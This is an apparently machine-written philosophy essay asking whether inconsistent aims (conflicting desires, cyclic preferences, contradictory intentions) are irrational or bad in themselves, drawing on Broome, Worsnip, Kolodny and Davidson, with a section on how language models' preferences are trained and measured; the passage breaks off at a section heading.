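# Inconsistent aims: whether they are bad in themselves, and whether AI training should penalise them

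## What does it mean for an agent's aims to be inconsistent?

An agent's aims are whatever it wants, prefers or pursues, and they are inconsistent when they don't fit together. Suppose a lawyer wants to become a partner at her firm and also wants long evenings at home. Partners there work until nine, so she will have to give up one or the other. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether such inconsistency is bad in itself or bad only because of what she stands to lose. The question now also arises in AI training. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train language models so that their answers to related questions agree.

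Inconsistency covers both conflict and incoherence. Aims conflict when an agent cannot fulfil them together, whether because of logic or circumstance. A set of preferences is incoherent when its structure is faulty, such as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Kinds of inconsistency

*Thinking about Conflicts of Desire* (Richardson 2009) gives a general definition of a conflict of desire, in which someone desires one thing, desires another, and recognises that both cannot come about. The lawyer's case fits this definition. But nothing in the idea of a partnership excludes free evenings, and if she moved to a firm that closes at five, the conflict would disappear without any change in her aims.

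Now suppose that the firm offers her the promotion. She wants to accept it for the work, and wants not to accept it for the sake of her evenings. She wants P and wants not-P, which looks worse. One reply is to redescribe the case so that the contradiction disappears. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, discuss a version by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a man would like wine with dinner but has logic exercises to mark afterwards. On Jackson's reading, the man ranks marking first, wine second and an evening with neither last, so his desires never contradicted each other. Feldman and Hazlett accept that some cases are like this but deny that all are. Some people want to have a child, want not to have one, and cannot say which would be better, so they have no ranking for the redescription to uncover.

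Marino (2009), in *On essentially conflicting desires*, doubts that the form "P and not-P" matters. She argues that it matters instead whether the agent could fulfil all her desires, and that essential conflicts are common and no worse for the agent than contingent ones. If she is right, the lawyer who wants and does not want the promotion is no worse off than the lawyer with the unlucky working hours.

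Preferences can be inconsistent in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective evaluation of one option against another. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The lawyer's preferences are not transitive if she prefers her big firm to a small one because its cases are more interesting, the small firm to a government office because it pays better, and the government office to the big firm because it leaves her evenings free. She has a sensible reason for each preference, but together they form a preference cycle. The encyclopedia gives a purer example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Any two boxes are equally attractive in two of the colours, so the third colour decides between them. That colour is different for each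 pair, and as a result box 1 is preferred to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

A cycle of preferences rules out a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that preferences do allow a utility function if they are complete (every pair has a ranking, ties included) and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same preferences as 100, 7, 0. But for the lawyer's three jobs, the big firm's number would have to be higher than the small firm's, the small firm's higher than the government office's, and the government office's higher than the big firm's, which is impossible because the big firm's number would then be higher than itself.

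Incomplete preferences leave some pair of options unranked, which differs from ranking them as equal. If the lawyer valued partnership and evenings exactly equally, an extra thousand a year for partners would settle the matter, but if she has no ranking, she may stay as stuck as before. Some gaps would close in one particular way if the agent learned or reflected more, and others could close in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for gaps that nothing will close because the agent cannot compare the two options, and gives the example of the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Many gaps do no harm. For example, someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

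The lawyer might also wish that she did not care about partnership. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire for a chocolate bar (an example from an AskPhilosophers answer on weakness of will), from higher-order desires about which desires to have. Feldman and Hazlett illustrate an unwelcome desire with a recovering addict who still craves the drug but judges it best to abstain. They do not call the addict ambivalent, because the addict has taken a side. A craving for a drug and a wish to be rid of that craving do not contradict each other in content, since one is about the drug and the other is about a state of mind. But the wish goes unfulfilled for as long as the craving lasts.

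An agent's choices can also change with the wording of the question. A recruiter asks the lawyer whether she would turn down a promotion that would take up her evenings, and she says no. Her husband asks whether she would give up their evenings for a promotion, and she says no again. Her answers conflict because both questions are about the same choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) separates coherence about the content of the options from invariance to irrelevant features of the question. An agent can rank its options coherently under each wording and still change its ranking when the wording changes.

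### Faults of structure and bad luck

Structural rationality is the supposed requirement that an agent's attitudes fit together, whatever their individual merits. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, tests for breaches by asking whether all the attitudes could succeed together. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and an intention only if the agent carries it out. An intention to accept a promotion and an intention to refuse it therefore fail the test, because doing both is logically impossible.

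Cyclic preferences also fail the test, provided that "better" is measured the same way in every comparison. If a preference for one job over another succeeds only when that job is better, then a cycle of preferences among three jobs succeeds only if each job is better than the next, all the way round, which is impossible. But if the lawyer's preferences tracked interest, pay and evenings separately, all three comparisons could be true together. They would contradict each other only if each preference also committed her to a view about which job is better overall. Fink concedes that the simple version of his account has a further gap, because some preferences may be only plans about what to do when facing a given pair of options. A cycle of such plans can succeed if the agent ends up with none of the options, for example by leaving the law.

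The lawyer's original wish for partnership and free evenings passes the test, since a kinder employer could offer both, and her not having them is bad luck. Her aims would be structurally at fault if she *intended* to have both while believing that she could not, because she could never carry out both intentions if that belief were true. A gap in her preferences also passes. If she gives opposite answers to the recruiter and her husband, she fails if she holds both preferences at the same time, but passes if she changed her mind in between.

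Plain desires are the hard case, and Fink leaves open whether conflicting ones are irrational. Followers of Hume may hold that rationality permits any pattern of desires, including wanting P while also wanting not-P. Philosophers also explain structural faults in different ways. Alex Worsnip looks for combinations of attitudes that people are disposed to give up once they notice them, while Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter look for combinations that guarantee that a person goes against some decisive reason. Fink objects to Worsnip that people can knowingly fail to intend what they think they ought to do. These philosophers disagree mostly about what makes the standard cases faulty, and less about whether contradictory intentions are among them.

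### Four claims about what is wrong

We can call the lawyer's aims inconsistent without deciding what, if anything, is bad about that. Critics may mean that inconsistency is irrational, that it is bad for the agent in itself, that it has bad effects, or that it is a sign of another problem. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Irrationality, in this sense, is a matter of how an agent's attitudes fit together, so an agent can avoid it and still do something terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows that a certain button will do it, and intends to press the button. His attitudes cohere, but on any view that ties reasons to what is of value, he ought not to intend to press it. The harder question is whether an incoherent agent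 thereby does something she ought not to do. Some philosophers think we ought to be coherent as such. Others hold that the incoherent agent always breaks some other requirement, or that coherence is only a standard of proper functioning, which a mind can fall short of without having a reason to meet it.

Something is bad in itself if it is bad apart from its effects, and instrumentally bad if it is bad only because of them. One way to test whether conflict is bad in itself is to compare two lawyers with the same career, evenings and moods, only one of whom has conflicting aims. If conflict is bad in itself, her life should be worse. But she also has an aim that goes unfulfilled, so a defender of the claim has to show that the clash adds something bad beyond the unfulfilled aim. It matters here whether each aim counts towards how well a life goes independently of the others, as atomism holds,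 or partly through its fit with them, as holism holds.

Whether inconsistent aims have bad effects is an empirical question, at least for people. Conflicting aims may cause delay, regret or wasted effort. A preference cycle may expose the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with. In *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, Brunning (2015) examines the usual arguments that people with divided minds act and fare badly, and finds the connection largely contingent. He argues that people's response to their own ambivalence usually does more damage than the ambivalence itself.

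He makes one exception, which falls under the last claim. He says that "obstructive ambivalence" is especially harmful because it manifests an underlying distortion in a person's ability to be motivated, and so in her ability to decide on the basis of her desires. If inconsistency is a symptom, removing it may not cure the underlying problem. For example, a lawyer who wavers between two jobs because she is exhausted will not recover from her exhaustion by ranking them.

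### Preferences in language models

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next each time. The adjustments improve the model's score on a formula called the training objective. Developers can add terms to this formula that reward or penalise other things.

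Later phases shape the model into an assistant. Some tasks have a correct answer, but there is none to the question of which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, an example from Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers and train a reward model on their verdicts. A reward model is a second model that gives an answer a single score, $r$. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

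$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

so a lead of one point means a probability of about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Lambert points out that the theory behind a single score assumes well-behaved preferences, whereas the people who supply the comparisons shift with framing and over time, and can be intransitive when the options get complicated. Some inconsistency is in the data before the model ever sees it.

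*Position* observes that training objectives mostly score a model's behaviour on each input separately. A model can therefore score well and still give inconsistent answers to two related questions. A consistency penalty is a term in the objective that lowers the score for such inconsistencies.

Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing the reward model's scores with the language model's own preferences. To measure those preferences, they use forced choice. The prompt describes two states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, asks which the model would prefer, and demands only "A" or "B" as the answer. Because models may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers also swap the order and pool the answers. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, put each pair to a model 20 times, ten in each order. If a model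 chose the parrot nine times when it came first and five times when it came second, its preference for the parrot would be 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent.

From many such percentages Mazeika and colleagues estimate a utility function that allows for noise. They treat the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and take the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ to be

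$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the gap between the two means relative to the noise, and $\Phi$ (the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal) converts it into a probability. If the fitted curves predict the model's choices well, those choices are close to what a single ranking would produce.

However, a result near 50 per cent, pooled across both orders, is ambiguous on its own. The model may be indifferent between the two options, or it may have no ranking of them, which the format gives it no way to express. It may also have answered "A" every time, which produces an even split because each option is labelled "A" half the time.

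A good fit also doesn't establish that the model wants anything. The method collects stated preferences, and a model might answer one way and act another. Mazeika and colleagues take their results as evidence of emergent values. Ajayi and colleagues, whose own tests found less coherence, contrast this with the view that a language model is a text generator with no evaluative core, able to play any number of characters. Part of the dispute is over what "preference" means. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choice and drop mental states, and on that definition a stable pattern of choices is a preference. Most economists did not follow him. On the most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wanting involves dispositions to act, so trying to get a mango is the basic sign of wanting one. Rival theories emphasise something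 different or something more. Picking "A" over "B" in a questionnaire is weak evidence by any of these standards. Talk of a model's preferences or aims therefore describes its behaviour and leaves open whether the model wants anything.

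## Are preferences to be judged one at a time or as a whole?

The lawyer with the preference cycle can defend each of her three preferences by pointing to the cases, the pay or the evenings. An atomist judges each preference by the reasons for and against it, and has no further criticism if all three pass. A holist thinks the lawyer could still be at fault because of how the preferences combine. Philosophers usually describe this as a dispute between reasons-based and coherence-based views of rationality.

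Part of the case for holism is that we can often spot incoherence without knowing which attitude is mistaken. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal may reject the first belief, an anarcho-capitalist may reject the second, and someone with no politics may have no view on either. All three can still agree that Ravi's beliefs don't fit together, without knowing anything about his evidence. But to judge whether it would be sensible for him to apply to medical school, they would need to know his chances of getting through it and what it would cost him.

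Examples involving immoral aims provide another part of the case. In one that Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational, but if irrationality were always a failure to respond to reasons, Jo would need a strong reason to use the cleaver, acquired just by adopting a murderous aim. In 1983, Darwall avoided this conclusion by treating coherence as a separate standard that implies nothing about what Jo has reason to do.

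### Broome and Worsnip on coherence

John Broome develops this separate standard in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), as a set of requirements on combinations of attitudes. These include not holding contradictory beliefs, and intending to do what one believes one ought to do. Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, explains one of Broome's requirements with the case of Chris, who intends to buy a boat and believes that he can do so only by borrowing money. If Chris will buy a boat, and must borrow to do it, then he will borrow. On Broome's account, to intend something is to set oneself to make it true, and to believe something is to take it as true. Chris therefore cannot rationally have this intention and this belief without intending to borrow.

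The relevant logic for preferences is that of "better than", which Broome holds is transitive, like "taller than". If someone's preferences express judgements about what is better, and she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she is therefore committed to something impossible. Broome does not think that the requirements of rationality need anything deeper in common. He believes that people have reason to meet them, but concedes that he cannot prove it.

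Alex Worsnip looks for what incoherent combinations of attitudes have in common. In *What is (in)coherence?*, he takes requirements of coherence to concern which combinations of attitudes are rational, and his book *Fitting Things Together* (2021) gives a test for the combinations that are not. Suppose a person knew exactly which attitudes she had and had them all consciously in mind. The attitudes are incoherent if it is in their nature that anyone holding them together under these conditions would be disposed to give up at least one. For example, a student says she intends to go to medical school, knows she must take the entrance exam, and doesn't intend to take it. If she thinks this over and feels no pull to change anything, we start to doubt that she ever intended to go.

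The test explains how incoherence is possible, since people often fail to consider their attitudes together, and a disposition can be blocked. It handles weakness of will, the case behind Fink's objection, less well. According to Kiesewetter's *Review of Fitting Things Together*, Worsnip is reluctantly willing to conclude that weakness of will may not be structurally irrational, although many philosophers treat it as a standard example of structural irrationality.

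Cycles of preference raise a similar doubt. When the lawyer sees that her three comparisons form a cycle, she may feel some pressure to revise one. Or she may feel none, because she was only reporting which job in each pair appeals to her more when she looks at that pair. By Worsnip's test, she is incoherent only if preferences by their nature come with this pressure. That seems plausible for considered judgments about which job is better, but much less so for passing attractions.

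### Wide and narrow scope

If rationality requires coherence, it matters exactly what it requires of someone who has gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* explains the options with Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life, and who does not intend to do it. Write $B$ for "Ava believes that she ought to", $I$ for "Ava intends to" and $R$ for "rationality requires that". A narrow-scope requirement says

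$$B \rightarrow R(I)$$

so that, given her belief, rationality requires Ava to intend the extermination. A wide-scope requirement says

$$R(B \rightarrow I)$$

so that rationality requires only that she not combine the belief with the lack of the intention. She can comply by forming the intention or by dropping the belief.

Under the narrow-scope requirement, Ava's belief alone implies that rationality requires her to intend mass murder. If we add that people have reason to do what rationality requires, she has given herself a reason for mass murder by believing something crazy. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and almost nobody accepts it. The derivation fails under the wide-scope requirement because $R$ covers the belief and the intention together, so we cannot conclude that rationality requires the intention on its own.

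Defenders of narrow scope reply that the two ways of complying are not equally good. Someone who forms an intention because she thinks she ought to act is reasoning well, whereas someone who drops a moral belief merely because she has no intention of acting on it seems to be making excuses. Niko Kolodny, the best-known critic of coherence, thinks that this asymmetry concerns how people revise their attitudes, and that people confuse it with claims about which states of mind are permissible. Kolodny (2007) argues that some requirements on the process of revision are narrow in scope. He concludes that if people had reasons to conform to rational requirements, implausible bootstrapping would follow, and he takes this to count against the claim that they have such reasons.

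The wide-scope reading looks much better for preference cycles. Suppose a narrow-scope rule requires the lawyer to prefer A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C. She prefers the big firm to the small one and the small one to the government office, so she must prefer the big firm to the government office. But she also prefers the small firm to the government office and the government office to the big firm, so she must prefer the small firm to the big one. The remaining pair of preferences likewise requires her to prefer the government office to the small firm. The rule therefore requires her to reverse every preference she has, and if she did, she would end up with the same cycle running the other way. None of her three preferences is the basis for the others, so there is no asymmetry to determine which she should give up, and the wide-scope rule requires only that she not hold all three.

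This makes the wide-scope demand modest. It does not favour either the job with the interesting cases or the one with the free evenings, and she could satisfy it by keeping her worst-supported preference and revising a better-supported one.

Even a wide-scope requirement may not prevent bootstrapping in Ava's case if people have reason to be coherent. Joseph Raz argued that a reason to do something is also a reason to take any effective means to it. Forming the murderous intention is an effective means to coherence, so Ava would have some reason to form it. Many philosophers reject Raz's principle because of cases like one of Broome's, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Killing yourself would be an effective way to stop feeling hungry, but it is odd to say that hunger gives you any reason to do it. Kieran Setiya's version of the argument relies only on reasons to take *necessary*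 means. If Ava is psychologically unable to give up her belief, she can become coherent only by forming the intention. Michael Bratman replies that the reason to be coherent lapses in such cases, because it comes from the value of governing oneself, and a person who cannot change her mind is not governing herself.

### Kolodny's error theory

Kolodny thinks there is no reason to be coherent as such ("Why Be Rational?", 2005). Coherence often serves people well, but not always, and someone who pursued it for its own sake would seem to be making a fetish of tidiness. It is also hard to see how such a reason would enter into anyone's thinking. A woman deciding whether it will rain looks at the sky and the forecast, not at which answer would match her other beliefs.

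Kolodny therefore has to explain why incoherence looks like a fault, and he does so in "The Myth of Practical Consistency" (2008). Take someone who believes that it will rain and also believes that it won't. Her evidence cannot adequately support both beliefs, so at least one of them goes against it. An onlooker can work this out without seeing the evidence or knowing which belief is at fault. He thinks we notice that something must be wrong with at least one of the attitudes and mistake this for something wrong with the combination. This is an error theory, meaning that it explains a widespread judgement while denying that the judgement is true.

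On this view, incoherence is a sign that at least one of a person's attitudes is not supported by her reasons. If Kolodny is right, the sign is very reliable, but a person who removes the incoherence by dropping the belief her evidence supported has made herself worse off by the only standard that counts. Kiesewetter, who defends a related view, uses "irrational" only for people whose attitudes guarantee a failure of this kind. Worsnip calls the claim behind all such accounts the Guarantee Hypothesis.

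The hypothesis faces a problem if reasons can permit each of several attitudes while the combination is still irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's example is a trip to the supermarket. Your reasons permit you either to go or to stay at home. You intend to go, you believe that you must get on your bike now to do so, and you do not intend to get on your bike. The intention to go is permissible because going is permissible, and the belief is well supported by evidence. Since you needn't go, you needn't get on your bike, so lacking the intention to do so seems permissible too. But the three together are plainly irrational.

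The lawyer can get into the same position with two job offers. Suppose her reasons permit her to accept either the big firm's offer or the government's, and she intends to accept both while knowing that she can take only one job. An atomist, who judges each intention separately, will approve of both. Kolodny and Errol Lord each reply that adopting an intention changes a person's reasons. Once she intends to join the big firm, she has a reason to do what that takes, which includes turning down the government. This is also bootstrapping, though it's less alarming than in Ava's case because the aim was permissible to begin with. But an atomist who gives this reply is letting one attitude determine what another must be like, as holists do.

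Kiesewetter instead argues that you have a reason against keeping an intention you will not carry out, because it may lead you to waste effort. The lawyer who intends to take both jobs, for example, may start house-hunting in two cities. I find this the more natural reply for an atomist, though a limited one.

If inconsistent aims are bad because they risk waste, each attitude can still be judged by ordinary reasons. But the fault is then instrumental, and would shrink if the risk of waste did. This explanation also has no obvious application to degrees of belief. Suppose someone's evidence permits a confidence of either 0.6 or 0.61 that it will rain, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 that it won't. If she settles on 0.61 and 0.4, each attitude is permissible but together they add up to more than 1, and she wastes nothing by having them. In this case atomists, who judge attitudes one at a time, have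 to deny that evidence ever leaves this sort of latitude, or say that it calls for a range of confidence rather than an exact figure.

Worsnip thinks that cyclic preferences also refute the hypothesis. Suppose that interest, pay and evenings have no common measure, so that the lawyer's reasons permit her to prefer either job in any pair. Then they permit each preference in the cycle. Kiesewetter replies that preferences typically go along with judgements about what is better, and that reasons cannot support a cycle of such judgements. Acting on a cycle is also imprudent, because of the money pump. That leaves cyclic preferences that come with neither such judgements nor intentions to act on them. Kiesewetter would rather give up the intuition that these are irrational than a theory that explains so much else. He adds that Worsnip also gives up intuitions for the sake of his own theory, for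 instance about weakness of will.

This seems fair for preferences, since few people have firm intuitions about a preference cycle that expresses no judgement and guides no choice. The two job offers are a harder case for the atomist, because the intuition that nobody should intend to take both jobs is as firm as any in the debate.

Holists also face a hard case, the preface paradox. An author believes every claim in her book, each on good evidence. She also believes that the book contains a mistake, and other people's books give her good evidence for this. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but she could make them consistent only by ignoring evidence. Some philosophers say that coherence and evidence conflict here, and if so, it is hard to believe that coherence should take priority. Worsnip has argued that the author's beliefs are not incoherent in the relevant sense, which preserves the requirement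 of coherence by separating it from logical consistency.

### Reasons to be coherent

Several philosophers have tried to answer Kolodny's question by deriving the reason for coherence from something else that matters, such as being an agent at all, governing oneself, or being intelligible to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that each proposal faces at least one of two objections. Coherence may not always be needed for the thing in question, or people may not always have reason to want that thing. Even if one of these proposals succeeded, incoherence would be bad only because it takes away or prevents something else that matters.

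Worsnip avoids this by making the reason basic. He thinks that if a combination of attitudes is incoherent, that is itself a reason to treat it as off limits when deliberating. The lawyer weighing her two offers should not consider "accept both" as a third plan, and she needs no further purpose to leave it out. Kiesewetter asks why the rules of coherence should differ from those of grammar. We usually have reason to speak grammatically, because we want others to understand us, but it would be strange to claim that we should avoid ungrammatical sentences for no further reason.

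Worsnip thinks that treating incoherent combinations as off limits is a fitting way to deliberate, as admiration is a fitting response to courage whether or not admiring does any good. He does not think it has value in its own right. So a philosopher can believe in irreducible requirements of coherence, and in basic reasons connected with them, and still deny that being more coherent in itself makes a life better. Someone who wants to show that conflict makes a life go worse needs [a separate argument about well-being].

 

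### Intentions and desires

Both sides agree that something is wrong with intending to take two jobs when only one is possible. Wanting both jobs is different, and Brunero reports an observation of R. Jay Wallace's that helps explain why. You can want global warming to end immediately while knowing that this is impossible, but you cannot intend it. An intention settles what you are going to do, and you plan around it, so your plans will conflict if you intend two things that exclude each other. Desires don't settle what you will do, so the lawyer who wants both jobs still has to decide, and her desires are among the things she will consider.

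Worsnip's test gives the same result. If the lawyer considers her two desires together and sees clearly that she cannot satisfy both, she may feel regret, but nothing in the nature of desire disposes her to stop wanting one of the jobs. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's list of likely structural faults includes contradictory intentions and cyclic preferences, but not conflicting desires. The closest case they mention is hoping for something one believes to be bad or impossible. They suggest this may be irrational, but say that philosophers have hardly studied such cases.

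Atomists have even less reason to object to conflicting desires. Evidence cannot adequately support both a belief and its denial, but two incompatible things can both be worth wanting. Kolodny's explanation relies on at least one of the conflicting attitudes being mistaken, which need not be true of desires. So the most common kind of inconsistency, in which someone wants more than she can have, is not a structural fault on either view. If it is bad, it must be because of its effects or what it does to the value of her life.

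Preferences fall somewhere between desires on one side and intentions and beliefs on the other. When the lawyer says that she prefers the big firm to the small one, she may be giving her verdict after weighing everything, which is close to an intention or a belief about what is best. Or she may mean that the big firm attracts her more, which is close to a desire. The word "preference" covers both, but the case against cyclic preferences is strong for verdicts and weak for attractions.

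### How much has to cohere?

Anyone who judges preferences as a whole has to say how large the whole is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who wants above all to be healthy, but who intends out of habit to smoke a cigarette and believes that he must light it to do so. If he then intends to light it, he becomes more coherent locally, because he now intends the means to his end. He remains incoherent globally, because smoking conflicts with what he wants most.

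Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that global coherence is a standard for human beings at all. He starts from experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them. In one, college students compared a job that paid \$31,500 with 15 days of holiday and a job that paid \$36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the better-paid job. Later the researchers asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday as attractive as the \$31,500 job with 15. Most students named a figure above \$36,500. Someone who says \$40,000, for example, implies that \$36,500 doesn't make up for the ten lost days of holiday, and so that she prefers the job she had turned down.

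Other researchers have found such reversals in many settings, including real betting. Kim accepts the explanation that people often construct preferences for the task in front of them rather than consult a standing list. He argues that to have one coherent set of preferences for every possible decision, a person would have to rank complete descriptions of how the world might be, down to the position of every particle, because any detail could matter to some choice. Nobody can grasp such a description. Kim compares the demand to asking people to rank dog whistles by how startling they sound, and insisting that the ranking be transitive. People cannot hear the whistles, so they have no ranking to which the requirement could apply.

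His argument is convincing against the demand that people *have* a complete and coherent ranking. It is less convincing against the wide-scope prohibition, which a person can obey by having few preferences or none. The students expressed clashing preferences about jobs they understood. A defender would have to say that they had no settled preference between the jobs and formed a new one in response to each question. They would then never have held contradictory preferences at the same time, and so would not have been incoherent. Donald Davidson thought that charges of incoherence could fail in this way on a much larger scale.

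### Davidson on attributing preferences

Davidson's holism concerns what it takes to have preferences at all. We can't observe preferences, so we infer them from behaviour. When the lawyer signs one contract and leaves another on the table, we infer that she prefers the first job. But we can infer this only if we assume something about her beliefs, because she might have misread the contracts. And we learn what she believes largely from what she says and does, which we can interpret only if we assume something about what she wants. Since we start out knowing neither, we can interpret her only by assuming that her beliefs and preferences mostly make sense together.

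In "Mental Events" (1970) Davidson compares this to measuring length. If one rod seems longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we suspect the ruler or wonder whether a rod expanded in the heat, rather than conclude that lengths can be circular. Likewise, if the lawyer's preferences seem circular, we first ask whether she changed her mind or misunderstood an offer. Worsnip can also explain why we reinterpret people this way, since he thinks a tendency towards coherence is part of what the attitudes are.

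Davidson did not think that people are perfectly coherent. In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974) he describes an experiment he ran with Merrill Carlsmith, in which people chose between the same pairs of options over a series of sessions. The options were too complicated for the participants to remember their earlier answers, and they received no payoffs until the end. Their early choices contained cycles, which became steadily rarer. Davidson still treated these people as having preferences despite a few cycles, because their other choices fit together.

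Suppose the lawyer's choices among jobs, flats and sandwiches formed no pattern under any interpretation we could devise. On Davidson's view, she would then have no determinate preferences, rather than thousands of badly organised ones, so an atomist would have none to assess one at a time. This is a more radical holism than Broome's or Worsnip's, because it makes the existence of each preference depend on its fit with others.

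The premise that most of a person's preferences must cohere gives little support to the claim that incoherence is a defect. It does not follow from this premise that anything is wrong with the few preferences that do not cohere. Some philosophers also argue that people must be able to violate a requirement for it to be one, so if a person could not have deeply incoherent preferences, there is no requirement against having them. The job experiment suggests, too, that preferences can be interpreted even when they cohere only locally. Researchers can predict that students will favour pay in one task and holidays in the other, and this is a sensible description of what the students prefer even though no single ranking of jobs fits both answers.

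### Redescribing the options

An interpreter who wants to read someone's preferences as coherent can also describe the options more finely. Broome discusses a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic. Maurice can reply that staying at home when the alternative is Rome differs from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, since only the second is cowardly. There are then four options instead of three, and he can rank them from best to worst without a cycle: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

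Anyone could give a reply like this one, however reasonable it sounds. The lawyer could treat taking the big firm's job over the small firm's as a different option from taking it over the government's, and do the same for the other two jobs. That makes six options, each of which appears in only one of her comparisons, so her preferences cannot link up into a cycle. A utility function that gives 1 to each of the three options she would choose and 0 to each of the three she would reject then fits all her choices. The same method works for any pattern of choices, including choices made by tossing a coin.

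Isaacs objects that utility representations are too easy to construct. If some description of the options always yields a utility function, then the existence of one for an agent's choices is no evidence that the agent is rational, or even that it has aims. A utility function is informative only when the descriptions are fixed independently and in advance, as when researchers fit utilities to a language model's answers about a set list of outcomes.

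In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome himself proposes restricting the redescriptions by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is worth avoiding, Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, and his preferences don't form a cycle. If the lawyer distinguishes two ways of taking the big firm's job only by the name of the firm she turned down, and that name isn't worth caring about, they count as the same outcome and her preferences still form a cycle.

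This keeps transitivity from being an empty requirement, but it creates a problem for the holist. We can't tell from their form alone whether the lawyer's preferences are cyclic. We first have to decide which differences between outcomes could justify a preference, and that is a judgement about particular preferences and the reasons for them. Broome uses this point against followers of Hume who accept transitivity but think that no single preference is irrational. Without some limits on what it is rational to care about, transitivity would forbid nothing.

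If the lawyer insists that she has six options, she escapes the cycle only by caring about a difference that gives her no reason to care. An atomist can criticise that one preference directly, without mentioning the cycle. Broome would say that she has a cycle and Kolodny that she has an unsupported preference, but in this kind of case they would be describing the same mistake.

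## Does conflict among aims make a life worse in itself?

The lawyer who wants both a partnership and free evenings breaks no rule of rationality, but the conflict could still make her life go worse. Whether it does depends on what well-being is, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to the simplest form of one leading theory, described in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), it is good in itself for people to get what they want and bad in itself for them not to. Stronger desires count for more. Getting what you want means only that the thing happens, so you can benefit without ever feeling satisfied.

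To work out how well a whole life goes, we can add up the results:

$$W = \sum_i s_i f_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of a desire, and $f_i$ is $+1$ if the person gets what she wants and $-1$ if she doesn't. Some desire theorists instead ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. The two methods can give different results, because someone may prefer a life in which she satisfies fewer desires.

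The additive version is atomist, because a satisfied desire of strength 5 adds 5 to a person's total, whatever her other desires are. Raibley explains in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* that holists think the relations among the parts of a life also matter. Some holists count conflict among a person's aims as one of these relations.

### Ana, Ben and Carla

Ana wants to move to the coast (P) and to publish a novel (Q), each with strength 5. She moves, but her publisher goes bankrupt and the novel never appears. Ben wants to move and also wants not to move, each with strength 5. He moves. Carla wants only to move, with strength 5, and she does. Suppose the three are alike in every other way, including their moods.

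Ana gains 5 from the move and loses 5 over the novel, for a total of 0. Ben gains 5 because he wanted to move and loses 5 because he wanted not to, so his total is also 0. Carla's total is +5. On this theory, Ben does worse than Carla because he has a frustrated desire and she has none, so the explanation doesn't need to mention conflict.

But the theory implies that Ben is as well off as Ana, whose aims never conflicted. If conflict is bad in itself, he must be worse off than she is.

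An atomist can agree that Ben started in a worse position in one respect, because Ana could have ended up with +10, whereas he was going to get 0 whether he moved or stayed. But the conflict also protected him from a worse result, since Ana could have ended up with −10. Both effects concern what Ben's aims allowed him to achieve, so they are instrumental effects of the conflict.

Ben's gain and loss are odd because they come from the same event. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, separates two versions of the desire theory. On the first, the good thing is whatever the person wants. The move is then good for Ben because he wants it, and presumably also bad for him because he wants not to move. On the second, the good thing is the combination of wanting something and getting it, so Ben's gain and loss are different states that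 share an event. Van Weelden prefers the first version but notes that the two can agree completely about how well off a person is. They agree in Ben's case, since his total is 0 on both.

### The case for holism

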